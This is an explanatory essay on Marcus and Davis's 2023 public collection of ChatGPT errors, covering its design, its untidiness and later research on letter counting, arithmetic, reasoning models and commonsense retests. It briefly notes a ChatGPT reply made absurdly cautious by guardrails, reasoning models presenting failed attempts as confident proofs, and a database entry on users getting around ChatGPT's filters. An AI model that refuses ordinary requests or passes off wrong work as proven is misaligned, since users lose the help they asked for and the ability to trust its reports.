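# Marcus and Davis's January 2023 catalogue of ChatGPT errors

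## The post, the error collection and what they claimed

In January 2023 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, a blog post about the mistakes of ChatGPT, which was then about six weeks old. Alongside it they opened a public spreadsheet (here "the collection") where anyone could record more. Marcus is a scientist, author and entrepreneur who has long criticized the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Davis is a professor of computer science at New York University who has written at length on commonsense reasoning, meaning the everyday conclusions about time, objects and people that most adults draw without effort. They had already co-written a book, *Rebooting AI*. The magazine Communications of the ACM reprinted the post.

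OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few days more than a million people had tried it. It ran on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the program calculates how probable each possible next token is, given everything written so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, which made it more helpful and less offensive, but it still produced its answers one token at a time.

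### The argument of the post

Marcus and Davis opened by claiming that ChatGPT was not particularly more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which it descended, and that it "made all the same kinds of mistakes that its predecessors did". The two had already tested GPT-3 in 2020 and 2022, and Davis lists those tests in *Reports on Informal Experiments*.

Eight figures, mostly screenshots, illustrated the claim. ChatGPT failed to count to four, got one-digit arithmetic wrong inside a simple word problem, confused the order of events in a story, and made mistakes about how physical objects behave. It could not connect a character's thinking with the character. It also hallucinated, meaning it invented false statements and presented them as fact, and it produced sexist and racist output. The last figure showed the opposite problem, an absurdly cautious reply that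 Marcus and Davis blamed on guardrails, the training or filtering meant to make a model refuse or soften some answers.

Marcus and Davis thought the return of the old mistakes was inevitable in a system trained to produce "one plausible-sounding word after another" without engaging with what the words mean. Training pushes the model's output towards text that resembles human writing. Many false statements also resemble human writing, and this kind of training does little to favour true statements over them.

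That explains well why errors happen, but it is a weaker argument that any particular error has to stay. The most plausible way to finish "two plus two equals" is also the correct way, and the same may become true of many more questions as models get bigger or better trained. Developers also changed the training goal later. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers usually train it partly on whether its final answers are right. If a reasoning model stops making one of the 2023 errors, a defender of the post can fairly reply that Marcus and Davis were talking about a different type of system. But then "inevitable" covers only a type of system that developers have since moved beyond.

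Their claim about reliability is more modest and easier to test. They wrote that ChatGPT could sometimes give acceptable answers in all of these areas, "but not reliably". Anyone who reran the experiments might see the same mistake, a different mistake or a correct answer. In the post, they were writing about a product that people were already using, and they did not discuss human extinction or predict when AI would match human abilities in general.

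Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had objected to this style of criticism before ChatGPT existed. His post *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that a model fails and concludes that they require true intelligence. Months or years later a bigger model does them, and the critics move on to slightly less trivial tasks. Alexander's example was a list of GPT-2's failures that Marcus had published in January 2020, including one about adding up trophies on a table. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus admitted to having "a shtick" and pointed out that Davis was a partner in it.

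The two sides disagree about whether a failure exposes a limit of the method or only of one model at one size. A dated, public list of failures should interest both, because anyone can put the old question to a newer model and see whether the error remains.

### Why outsiders needed a record

OpenAI may well have tracked errors internally, but outside scientists could not see any records it kept. Users' reports were scattered across social media, and a Twitter thread that falsely claimed the problems were solved had reached a surprisingly large audience. Marcus and Davis also gave three reasons why LLMs are hard to study from outside.

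Marcus and Davis noted that ChatGPT chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Their example was a question about the gender of the first female US president. (The published text left out the word "female", as a reader pointed out, and so does the reprint.) ChatGPT had sometimes answered correctly, sometimes answered wrongly and sometimes dodged the question. A single screenshot therefore proves little beyond the fact that ChatGPT can give that answer.

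In an early entry in the collection, contributor Rolf Schwitter asked ChatGPT four times on 1 January 2023 which of three apartments was the best choice, given their prices, star ratings and noise. It picked the same apartment every time, correctly by Schwitter's account, but gave four different justifications. Two of them contradicted each other on whether the apartment was on a noisy main street.

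Answers also depend on a model's training text. A model may solve a problem because that text contained a near-copy, and Marcus and Davis cited evidence that even the accuracy of a model's arithmetic varies with how common the numbers are in the text. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's training text, so outsiders could not tell how far a correct answer reflected a general ability. Marcus and Davis concluded that "no single example can suffice". Outsiders could at best document general tendencies.

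A crowd also asks a wider range of questions than two people would. Marcus and Davis had been considering such tests for three years, and simple arithmetic in particular, before they thought to check whether the systems could count. They found strangers' tests often more creative than their own, and in many ways as good as published benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. They had seen the same thing a few weeks earlier with Galactica, a scientific LLM from Meta. Users reacted so fiercely that the public version disappeared within 48 hours.

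The open-endedness of LLMs is a very good reason to keep an open list of errors with many contributors. But any one answer may be a result of random variation or may be repeated from training text that readers can't see. It is therefore more important to know how often the model fails over many similar questions, which requires recording its successes too.

### What the collection held

Marcus and Davis recruited five friends to help (Jim Hendler, William Hsu, Evelina Leivada, Vered Shwartz and Michael Witbrock), and Michael Ma provided technical support. Contributors had to name the model, describe the error briefly and supply either a screenshot or the text of the exchange. They also had to give an email address, which the organisers wanted for verification and did not publish. They could add a category, a link and further comments. Anyone could read the collection at any time.

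The sheet begins with a test row by Marcus. The next 97 entries date from 5 to 10 January 2023, the collection's first days, and may be only part of what it eventually held. Its final size is unclear. Contributors could invent their own labels, and about a quarter of the entries have more than one, so the counts below add up to more than 97.

| Label | Entries | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 29 | River-crossing puzzles, riddles about liars |
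| Misinformation / factual error | 24 | Invented references, imaginary presidents |
| Math | 22 | Counting words, questions about primes |
| Physical reasoning | 17 | Eclipses, a nail in a wall, poured water |
| Temporal reasoning | 6 | The order of events, calendar dates |
| Bias | 4 | The scientist as a white man |

Another 17 entries carry none of these labels. Their contributors filed them under headings such as spelling, psychological reasoning, buggy code and "botched document summary".

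*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) divides errors more simply into factual errors and reasoning errors. In its example of a factual error, ChatGPT was asked about the computer science department at the University of Liverpool and named people who had never belonged to it. By this division, the early collection contains many more reasoning errors than factual ones. Of its 97 entries, 59 have at least one label for logic, math, physical reasoning or temporal reasoning, and 24 are labelled as misinformation. Seven entries are in both groups.

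Those proportions reflect the choices of a few busy contributors as much as they reflect ChatGPT. Davis posted 40 of the 97 entries, including 10 of the 17 on physical reasoning, a subject close to Davis's own research. Jim Salsman posted eight, six of them labelled logic. In 27 of Davis's 40 entries, the example came from someone else: tweets, posts on Facebook and LinkedIn, seven experiments by Andrew Sundstrom, and one example by Marcus. This was useful, since the collection was meant to gather scattered reports, but it also means that Davis's sense of which failures were interesting shaped a good part of the list.

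The sheet was also untidy. Schwitter's apartment problem appears twice, the second time with a screenshot. A variant of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle from Bill Benzon also appears twice. Davis submitted Max Little's question about why genes code for different types of stars after seeing it on Twitter, and Little submitted it too. Evelina Leivada's entry about the price of a candy has the link and time stamp of an unrelated entry about epigenetics. Another entry is about Midjourney, an image generator, which had drawn a polar bear teaching a class of only white boys. A few contributors logged things that are hard to call errors, such as dull advertising slogans.

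### What a list of failures can show

The form collected only failures, so the collection cannot provide an error rate, meaning the share of answers that are wrong on a defined set of questions. This gap in the design matters much more than the untidiness.

Salsman gave ChatGPT five logic riddles from a BuzzFeed page, and it got three wrong and two right. The test was small, but it did measure how often ChatGPT succeeded. The spreadsheet lists the three wrong answers as separate failures and mentions the two correct ones only in the comments. For the other entries, readers usually can't tell how many questions the contributor asked before ChatGPT made a mistake. With more than a million early users, a list of 97 mistakes would be easy to fill whether ChatGPT got simple questions wrong half the time or once in a thousand.

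The form also did not require contributors to repeat their tests, though Schwitter ran a problem four times and a few others tried again after a bad answer. The organisers collected no human answers for comparison either. Many entries hardly need one, since most adults can count the letters in a word, but it would help with Leivada's puzzle, in which a chocolate bar and a candy cost €1.10 together and the bar costs €1 more than the candy. A model related to ChatGPT answered that the candy costs ten cents, when the right answer is five. Many people make the same mistake when they first hear this type of puzzle. The model's later claim that five cents was impossible is more telling than its first mistake.

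Marcus and Davis acknowledged that their categories were rough, arbitrary and incomplete. They also said that they screened examples lightly and included some they did not find convincing, because they preferred to include too much rather than too little. They said they left out positive examples because a site called ShareGPT already collected ChatGPT conversations of all kinds. But ShareGPT held conversations that people chose to share, so both collections were self-selected, and comparing them could not show how often ChatGPT made errors.

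Their better defence was that the collection served as a counterweight to some press coverage, which they complained stressed ChatGPT's successes without seriously examining its errors. They singled out a New York Times article by Kevin Roose. A list of failures suits that purpose, because anyone who believed that ChatGPT had mastered simple tasks could find dozens that it had failed and try them personally. Marcus and Davis also wrote that few people realised how "pervasive or broad in scope" the errors were. The entries show that the errors were broad, but not that they were pervasive, because a list of failures doesn't measure how often they occur.

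A reader commenting under the post suggested testing a new system by drawing perhaps 20 entries from the collection at random, putting them to the system and counting the good answers. The reader cautioned that a person would have to judge the replies, and that developers might patch the exact prompts to look good, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars for emissions tests.

Every question was on the list because a model had failed it at least once. Answers vary by chance, so even the same model would probably get some of them right on a second try. One reader tried to reproduce the post's examples and reported that ChatGPT got everything right, which could be due to an update or to chance. Retesting old failures is informative mainly when someone repeats the tests several times or adds new questions of the same kind.

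### Other archives, and an offer to share

A GitHub user started another list of errors on 2 January 2023, three days before the first entry in Marcus and Davis's collection. *Failure archive for ChatGPT and similar models* (giuven95, 2023) gathered errors by ChatGPT and by Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and marked some of them as no longer reproducible. Marcus and Davis's form had no field for that, so when OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from producing one of the biased outputs, Davis could record the change only in the comments. The GitHub archive was last updated on 7 April 2023.

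In *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023), Ali Borji turned similar material into a research paper, citing both the collection and the GitHub list. Borji sorted the failures into eleven categories, including reasoning, factual errors, math, coding and bias, and acknowledged that the categories were arbitrary. The paper is more generous than the post, crediting ChatGPT with fluent and comprehensive answers that surpassed those of earlier public chatbots. Borji noted that some of the errors had already disappeared by 30 January, and released eight versions of the paper between 6 February and 3 April 2023, a sign of how quickly ChatGPT was changing. The categories made the failures easier to discuss, but there was still no count of successes to compare them with.

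The collection led to at least one similar project. In *AI in Business & Entrepreneurship*, Fox invited professionals to submit errors that AI systems made in business tasks, and named the Marcus and Davis project as the inspiration.

For a while, it seemed possible that some of the collection would also appear in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. The database's head, Sean McGregor, asked in the comments under the post whether it might mirror entries that met its criteria. One of the organisers agreed, provided that the database credited and linked to their site. McGregor's request fitted a plan that McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) had proposed the month before in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. They would group repeated cases as "variants" of a known incident if they had the same causes, similar harms and the same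 AI systems. They expected to begin soon with bad text from generative models.

Nothing seems to have come of it. The AI Incident Database (2023) did build a system for variants, which it presented early that year as a way to handle large numbers of deepfakes. But Lam (2023) didn't mention the collection in *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues*, a review that March of ChatGPT cases from cheating students to fake citations. The database's *Incident 420*, on users who got around ChatGPT's filters, includes a tweet by Steven Piantadosi, who was also the source of the post's figure on sexism and racism, but it lists no variants. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) still described variants as something the database had "proposed" in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

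McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, conceded that the hoped-for network of shared incident data had not materialised, and mainly blamed companies' fear of lawsuits and the politics of government reporting. Neither would have stopped anyone from copying a volunteers' spreadsheet. The database's definition of an incident, which requires an alleged harm or near harm, is a likelier obstacle. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word has harmed nobody, so most entries were not variants of any known incident. Even the most alarming entry, in which a simple math error led to dangerously bad medical advice, came from an experiment by Sundstrom.

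## Counting, arithmetic and logic puzzles

In late December 2022, Davis found that ChatGPT could not count a list of four things it had just written. Other errors in the collection were just as basic. ChatGPT miscounted the words in a sentence, failed to pick out the third sentence of a text it was quoting, and insisted that some palindromes were not palindromes. Several contributors found it miscounting letters. When Andrew Steckley asked whether "hypochondriac" has nine letters, ChatGPT failed to count the 13 it has.

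Alley Stoughton asked whether any prime numbers differ by exactly 3. ChatGPT listed five pairs (2 and 5, 3 and 6, 5 and 8, 11 and 14, 17 and 20) and added a "proof" that there are infinitely many. Only 2 and 5 work, because if two whole numbers differ by 3, one of them is even, and the only even prime is 2. The other four pairs each contain an even number larger than 2. Mathematicians have written a great deal about whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and ChatGPT may have produced text that resembled that writing.

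### Two puzzles worked through

Leivada's candy puzzle needs one line of algebra. If the candy costs x euros, the chocolate bar costs x + 1, and together they cost x + (x + 1) = 1.10. So 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05, or five cents. The model's answer of ten cents would put the bar at €1.10 and the total at €1.20. After Leivada pointed this out, the model eventually answered that the bar alone cost more than €1.10 and that the two items together cost exactly €1.10.

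Jim Salsman found the second puzzle on Twitter. Three boxes, A, B and C, are in a stack. C is immediately below A, and B is higher than C. Which box is on top? The answer is B. It is above C and can't be between A and C, because those two touch, so it must be above A. ChatGPT answered that A was on top.

Salsman then restated the puzzle without boxes, asking for an order of the letters A, B and C in which C immediately follows A, and B comes before C. The structure is the same, with "immediately following" replacing "immediately below" and "before" replacing "higher up", and the answer is again B, A, C. ChatGPT answered ABC, which meets the second condition but breaks the first. So its trouble with the boxes was probably not just trouble picturing physical objects, although Salsman recorded only one answer to each version. ABC is also by far the most common order of those letters in ordinary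 writing.

ChatGPT got even a famous puzzle wrong when Hector Palacios gave it Wikipedia's description. A farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. ChatGPT took the goat across, then the cabbage, then the wolf, which leaves the goat alone with the cabbage while the farmer goes back for the wolf. The farmer has to bring the goat back with him when he returns from the second crossing. ChatGPT's training text very likely contained this solution many times, but that didn't guarantee that ChatGPT would reproduce it.

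### Why ChatGPT got them wrong

The letter-counting errors arise because an LLM receives each word as one or more tokens, which users can't see, rather than as a row of letters. It has to learn from its training text which letters each token contains.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked eight small and mid-sized models how many characters a word has. When the models answered directly, they were right on 97.7% of one-token English words but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. A model can probably learn the length of a common one-token word as a fact, whereas it has to add up the pieces of a longer one. Longer words are harder to count anyway, which may explain part of the drop. But the team also tested random strings of the same lengths, which split into smaller tokens. Across all six of the team's tasks, English and random text differed clearly in 25 comparisons,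 and the random text was easier in 23 of them. If unfamiliar text were the problem, the random text should have been harder.

Tokens make letters harder to get at, but a model can recover them and still give the wrong count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small models questions such as how many times "i" appears in "distribution". The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models, which had to give it immediately, did little better than guessing. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the count from the models' internal activity, and found that information about the letters was present in the early and middle stages of the calculation. The last stages often suppressed the right answer in favour of a wrong one.

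Answering immediately puts a model at a disadvantage. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so if its reply begins with the answer, it has nowhere to write intermediate results. To multiply 99 by 55 on paper, a person works out 99 × 5 = 495 and 99 × 50 = 4,950, writes both down and adds them to get 5,445. A model that starts its reply with the "5" of 5,445 must already have done most of that work.

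In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, with no tools and a limit of ten tokens per reply. The best model got 60.8% right and the worst 25.0%. Another, Qwen3.5-2B, got about two thirds right when neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5% when both had three. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so it had learned roughly how big the answer should be but couldn't work it out exactly.

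*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from February 2026, cites related work in which models could find the first digit of a product but not the last. The last digit is much easier for a person. The product of 47,323 and 19,223 must end in 9, because 3 × 3 = 9 and the other digits don't affect the last one.

The collection includes Salsman's report that ChatGPT lost track of the total number of chits in a series of trades, but could recover if asked to show the math for each trade.

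Marcus and Davis had also pointed to evidence that language models' accuracy at arithmetic depends on how common the numbers are in their training text. For *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues took three models whose training text was public, counted how often each number appeared in it, and asked the models to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. A model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well on common and rare numbers.

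After seeing two solved examples, GPT-J, the largest model tested, got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the least common tenth. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Common numbers are often round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 67, so frequency may not account for the whole gap. Lack of exposure can't explain it either, since even the "rare" numbers appeared in the training text millions of times.

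### Written steps, checkable answers and code

In October 2023 Marcus still thought that more training would not fix this. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. A pocket calculator gets 100% because it follows a procedure. Marcus argued that an LLM never learns such a procedure and only does well on problems close to those it has seen. Marcus wrote that some kind of hybrid might work, but that "LLMs on their own remain stuck".

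In 2022 researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and math problems if users asked them to think step by step. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which wrote out its steps without being asked. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check whether the final answer is right. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the models learned to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes.

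In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI reported a large improvement on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high school math students in the United States. The company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 1.8 questions on average, and o1 solved 11.1.

The new training weakened the effect of familiar text but didn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1-preview messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 92% of them when the hidden message was very probable English, but 47% when it was improbable. On unusual versions of common tasks, o1-preview did much better than older models. It was almost perfect at making acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first, though it needed far more tokens to do so. These results come from the first reasoning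 model, and developers had released several later generations by late 2026.

Writing code is another way to avoid these errors. Bill Benzon watched ChatGPT fail at a variant of the Towers of Hanoi in January 2023 and wondered in the collection what would have happened if it had written a program instead. Within months, OpenAI let GPT-4 write and run programs. A program multiplies exactly even when the numbers are rare, so the model only has to write the right program and read the result correctly.

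### Davis's own tests

Davis kept testing, and his results are some of the best evidence of how far these changes went, because he wanted to find failures and published every question. Davis and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, wrote 105 new science and math problems for *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023). They gave GPT-4 either Wolfram Alpha, a calculation engine, or Code Interpreter, which runs Python programs.

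| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems by Davis | 8.25 | 10 |
| 53 problems that need no calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| 20 numerical problems by Aaronson | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| All 105 | 53.25 | 58 |

Random guessing would have scored about 22.6 on the 53 problems that needed no calculation, so GPT-4's results there were poor. In one problem, Joe and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, and the question is whether this is possible. It is, because the lake is long, but both versions of GPT-4 answered no. The tools also caused problems, as when GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times to find the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it could give the date without help.

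Davis and Aaronson warned that their scores meant little in themselves, since they had chosen the problems to suit their own tastes. Comparing scores on the same problems over time is more informative. A year later, Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the problems to o1-preview and found a significant improvement, though the results were still short of perfect and the model still had difficulty with spatial reasoning. The comparison is weakened because the questions and answers had been online for a year by then and could have been in o1-preview's training text.

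The next test, *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025), mostly avoided this weakness by using new questions, with only three taken from earlier sets. The problems needed no more than high school or early college math but were meant to be slightly unusual. Davis guessed that a capable math major with suitable software would get 80–90%. In June 2025, o4-mini-high with web search got about 83–86%, depending on partial credit. OpenAI's o3 got 68–78%, and o4-mini-high without web search got 65%. The sample was too small to be sure that web search helped, and it is unclear why it would help with geometry problems.

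The best model made mistakes that a person might make. One question asked for every x whose product with its "ceiling" (x rounded up to a whole number) lies between 32 and 50. The model gave only positive solutions, but x = −6.5 also works, since it rounds up to −6 and −6 × −6.5 = 39. On another problem, which had taken Davis three hours, all three models found a simpler proof using a theorem that Davis didn't know. Davis, who described the problems' author as "a notorious AI-skeptic", concluded that it would now be laborious to collect many problems at this level that the best model got wrong. In January 2023, Twitter users were finding failures on much easier questions within minutes.

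### False proofs and checked proofs

Between those two tests, Davis and Marcus shifted their criticism from the models' ability to solve problems to the way they presented failed attempts as solutions. *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) discussed an experiment in which a team of scientists gave six leading reasoning models the problems from the March 2025 USA Math Olympiad, hours after the contest ended. None scored above 5%. Davis and Marcus did not think this shameful, as many research mathematicians would struggle with the problems too. They objected that the models always presented their answers as proofs, whereas students usually know when they haven't found one.

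A false proof can fool even an AI researcher. Lucas Nestler accused the team of faking its results and posted a proof by o3 as evidence, but Davis and Marcus showed that this proof was wrong too. Others suggested that better prompts would have helped. Davis and Marcus replied that nobody had shown this, and that students in the contest don't need to be told to think hard. The complaint about made-up proofs goes back to at least January 2023, when Davis added a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to the collection, with a comment that nobody could expect an LLM to prove the theorem, but that it should not make up a proof.

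They contrasted these models with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in a formal language. A separate proof checker tests every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails, so AlphaProof may find no proof, but it can't return a wrong one. This answers their complaint where it applies. However, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, and most questions that people ask a chatbot have no formal version.

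The low scores were out of date within months. By July 2025 reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is harder than the American contest. AI systems then moved on to problems that no human had solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model settled the unit distance problem, a well-known question about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which a mathematical institute had offered prizes of a million dollars each.

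The small models that still miscount letters in the same year are very different systems. Bolton and colleagues tested tiny models and barred them from using the tools that commercial models often use for large calculations. Larger size and written reasoning also help with counting. Larni and colleagues found that accuracy on word length rose from 70% to 96% between the smallest and largest models of one family. With written reasoning, the models they tested got 75% of the longest English words right, compared with 46% without it. But one model recognized palindromes less often with written reasoning (89%) than without it (95%). No model could reliably copy out the characters between two given positions in a long text, and the best scored under 7%.

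### Whether the written steps do the work

In December 2022 Andrew Sundstrom found that ChatGPT correctly continued a sequence of primes, but then explained it as the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Researchers still disagree about how far reasoning models' explanations are also unrelated to their answers, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described in July 2026.

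Nobody in the dispute denies that reasoning models give better answers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the written steps don't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that removing many of them does no harm. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could sometimes work as well as words. Another team found that 30–60% of the steps in leading open models had very little effect on the final answer. Kambhampati suspects that the steps help the model retrieve something close to an answer it has seen, much as people mumble to jog their memory.

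Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejected this. He said that the failures in a well-known study by Apple researchers came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete, and that the model behind the unit distance proof was "reasoning like a human would", without a proof checker. OpenAI published only a summary of that model's reasoning, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't check Bubeck's description against the raw steps.

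The experiments with dots and wrong steps are good evidence that a model's explanation may not be how it got its answer. They are weaker evidence that the extra tokens do nothing, since even a row of dots gives the model more calculation before it answers. It is hard to see how retrieval alone could settle a question that had been open for decades, unless "retrieval" includes combining old ideas in new ways, which is also much of what mathematicians do. Most of the experiments also used smaller models than the ones that produced those proofs.

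The dispute matters less for mathematical results, because people or programs can check a proof whatever produced it. Mitchell is concerned about questions where no such check exists, and where a user may trust an answer because the steps shown with it look sensible.

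## Everyday reasoning about time, objects and people

Everyday questions rarely have answers that a program can check, so a person has to judge each reply. This was easy for most of the collection's entries on commonsense reasoning. Colin Hayhurst told ChatGPT that a spider ate a fly, a lizard ate the spider and then the fly ate the lizard, and asked which was still alive. A dead fly can't eat a lizard, but ChatGPT did not point this out. Davis gave ChatGPT a short story from *Rebooting AI*, and it got the order of events wrong.

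Thera Crane asked whether to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on Friday the 13th. ChatGPT replied that this was only a superstition. It then confirmed that New Year's Day was Friday, 13 January, and said New Year's Eve was Thursday, 29 December. When Crane asked how many days separated the two, it answered four, although the dates it had just given are 15 days apart. Crane got the idea from research on false assumptions that people don't challenge in conversation, so a person might have made the first mistake too. But few people would then have defended it by claiming to have looked at the calendar, as ChatGPT did.

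More of the entries concern physical objects. Henry Minsky asked which container has more water in it after someone pours a cup of water from a tall, thin glass into a wide pot. ChatGPT chose the pot "because it has more space to hold the water". The pot does end up with more, since the glass is now empty, but ChatGPT's reason confused how much a container can hold with how much is in it. Salsman found another example on Twitter, in which 20 balls lie on a floor, one blue and the rest red. The ball closest to the blue one must be red, but when asked its colour, ChatGPT answered that nobody could tell without more information, and two hints from Salsman didn't help.

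Only two of the 97 early entries are labeled "psychological reasoning", too few to support much of a conclusion. In one, Davis used a passage from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder, and ChatGPT failed to work out how a character would have reasoned in a hypothetical situation. In the other, from Marcus, it failed to predict a reaction. Sundstrom also found that ChatGPT didn't understand an old joke about inflation. But when Davis asked it directly why a $50 bag of groceries was so much lighter than 20 years earlier, one of its four explanations was right, so it could produce the relevant fact but had not used it to explain the joke.

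### The diagnosis and the rival view

Marcus had written in January 2020 that systems like GPT-2 "have no real sense of time, or place, or causality". In another version of this criticism, which the essay *against llm reductionism* quotes and disputes, he blamed "a lack of cognitive models of the world". A cognitive model here is an internal record of who and what is in a situation, which changes as events happen. Someone who pictures Minsky's question starts with a cup of water in the glass and none in the pot, then moves the water to the pot, and can answer almost any question about the water from that picture. On this account, an LLM has no such record, only very detailed knowledge of which words tend to follow which.

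In one test, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, and can't smell anything wrong. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis thought this was because words about death often follow a build-up of that kind.

GPT-3 was also given versions with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. With randomness turned off, its answers all had the drinker ending up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. A program that gave this ending whatever the drink would have scored the same on these three versions, so only the grape juice version tests whether the answer depends on the drink.

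The rival view is that LLMs acquire something like a cognitive model as they get larger and better trained. Keeping track of where the water is makes it easier to predict the next sentence of a story about pouring water, so training may produce that ability without anyone building it in. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, was more cautious. He thought Marcus might be right that some ingredient was missing, but that none of Marcus's examples revealed it, because the next model kept getting them right. Fixing an example doesn't prove that a model understands, either. Alexander noted that someone could easily fix a particular silly habit of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, without making it intelligent.

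### Retests from 2020 to 2023

Marcus, Davis and others put many of the same prompts to successive models.

| Date | Model | Prompts | Right | Flawed or questionable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | GPT-3 | 157 tests, about 80 distinct | 71 | 16 | 70 |
| 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 6 that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
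| June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 80 from the 2020 set | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 15 that GPT-2 or GPT-3 had failed | 15 | 0 | 0 |

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) includes every result from the first row but calls the totals "essentially meaningless". Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts it handled well and kept no record of them. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3 itself, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests.

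Alexander produced the next two rows. He argued that the prompts caused some of the remaining errors. GPT-3 was continuing a text, not answering a question, and it completed a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, with the speaker's claim to speak fluent Spanish. Alexander thought this was a sensible guess, because Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he rewrote the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3's completion was English.

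In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied by rerunning almost the whole 2020 set. They agreed that the newer model strayed off topic less and made subtler errors, but by their count its success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, which could be chance. Their grading was strict. In one scenario, a diner has soup but no spoon. GPT-3 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, then added that the diner could ask for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. Davis and Marcus marked the answer a failure because it mentioned a fork.

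They also objected that Alexander was "tipping the scales" by retesting only failures, which could reveal improvement but never decline. For example, a model that guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions gets about 50 wrong. Retesting only those 50 would turn up about 25 right answers, but would miss the 25 or so earlier successes that the model would now get wrong.

Davis and Marcus gave the example of a sum in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, which makes seven. GPT-3 answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five. The objection is correct, but this example is weak evidence that the model had got worse at such sums, because they ran the prompt only once in 2022, at a setting that allowed a good deal of randomness.

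In 2023 a reader of Alexander's post gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from it and judged every answer correct. The coin-tossing problem can't explain a perfect score, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 was much better at prompts like these. The test can't show whether GPT-4 had started to fail at anything else. The reader also asked only for short answers, and used only the prompts Alexander had quoted, not Marcus's full lists.

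The prompts had also been online for some time, and Alexander had published correct answers to most of them, so GPT-4 may have learned some of the answers from its training text. Another user changed the details of a couple of prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This makes memorisation less likely, though the test was small.

Nobody seems to have published a retest of the January 2023 collection. Its commonsense questions are much easier than the tasks models now do routinely, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably fail few of them.

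### The car wash question

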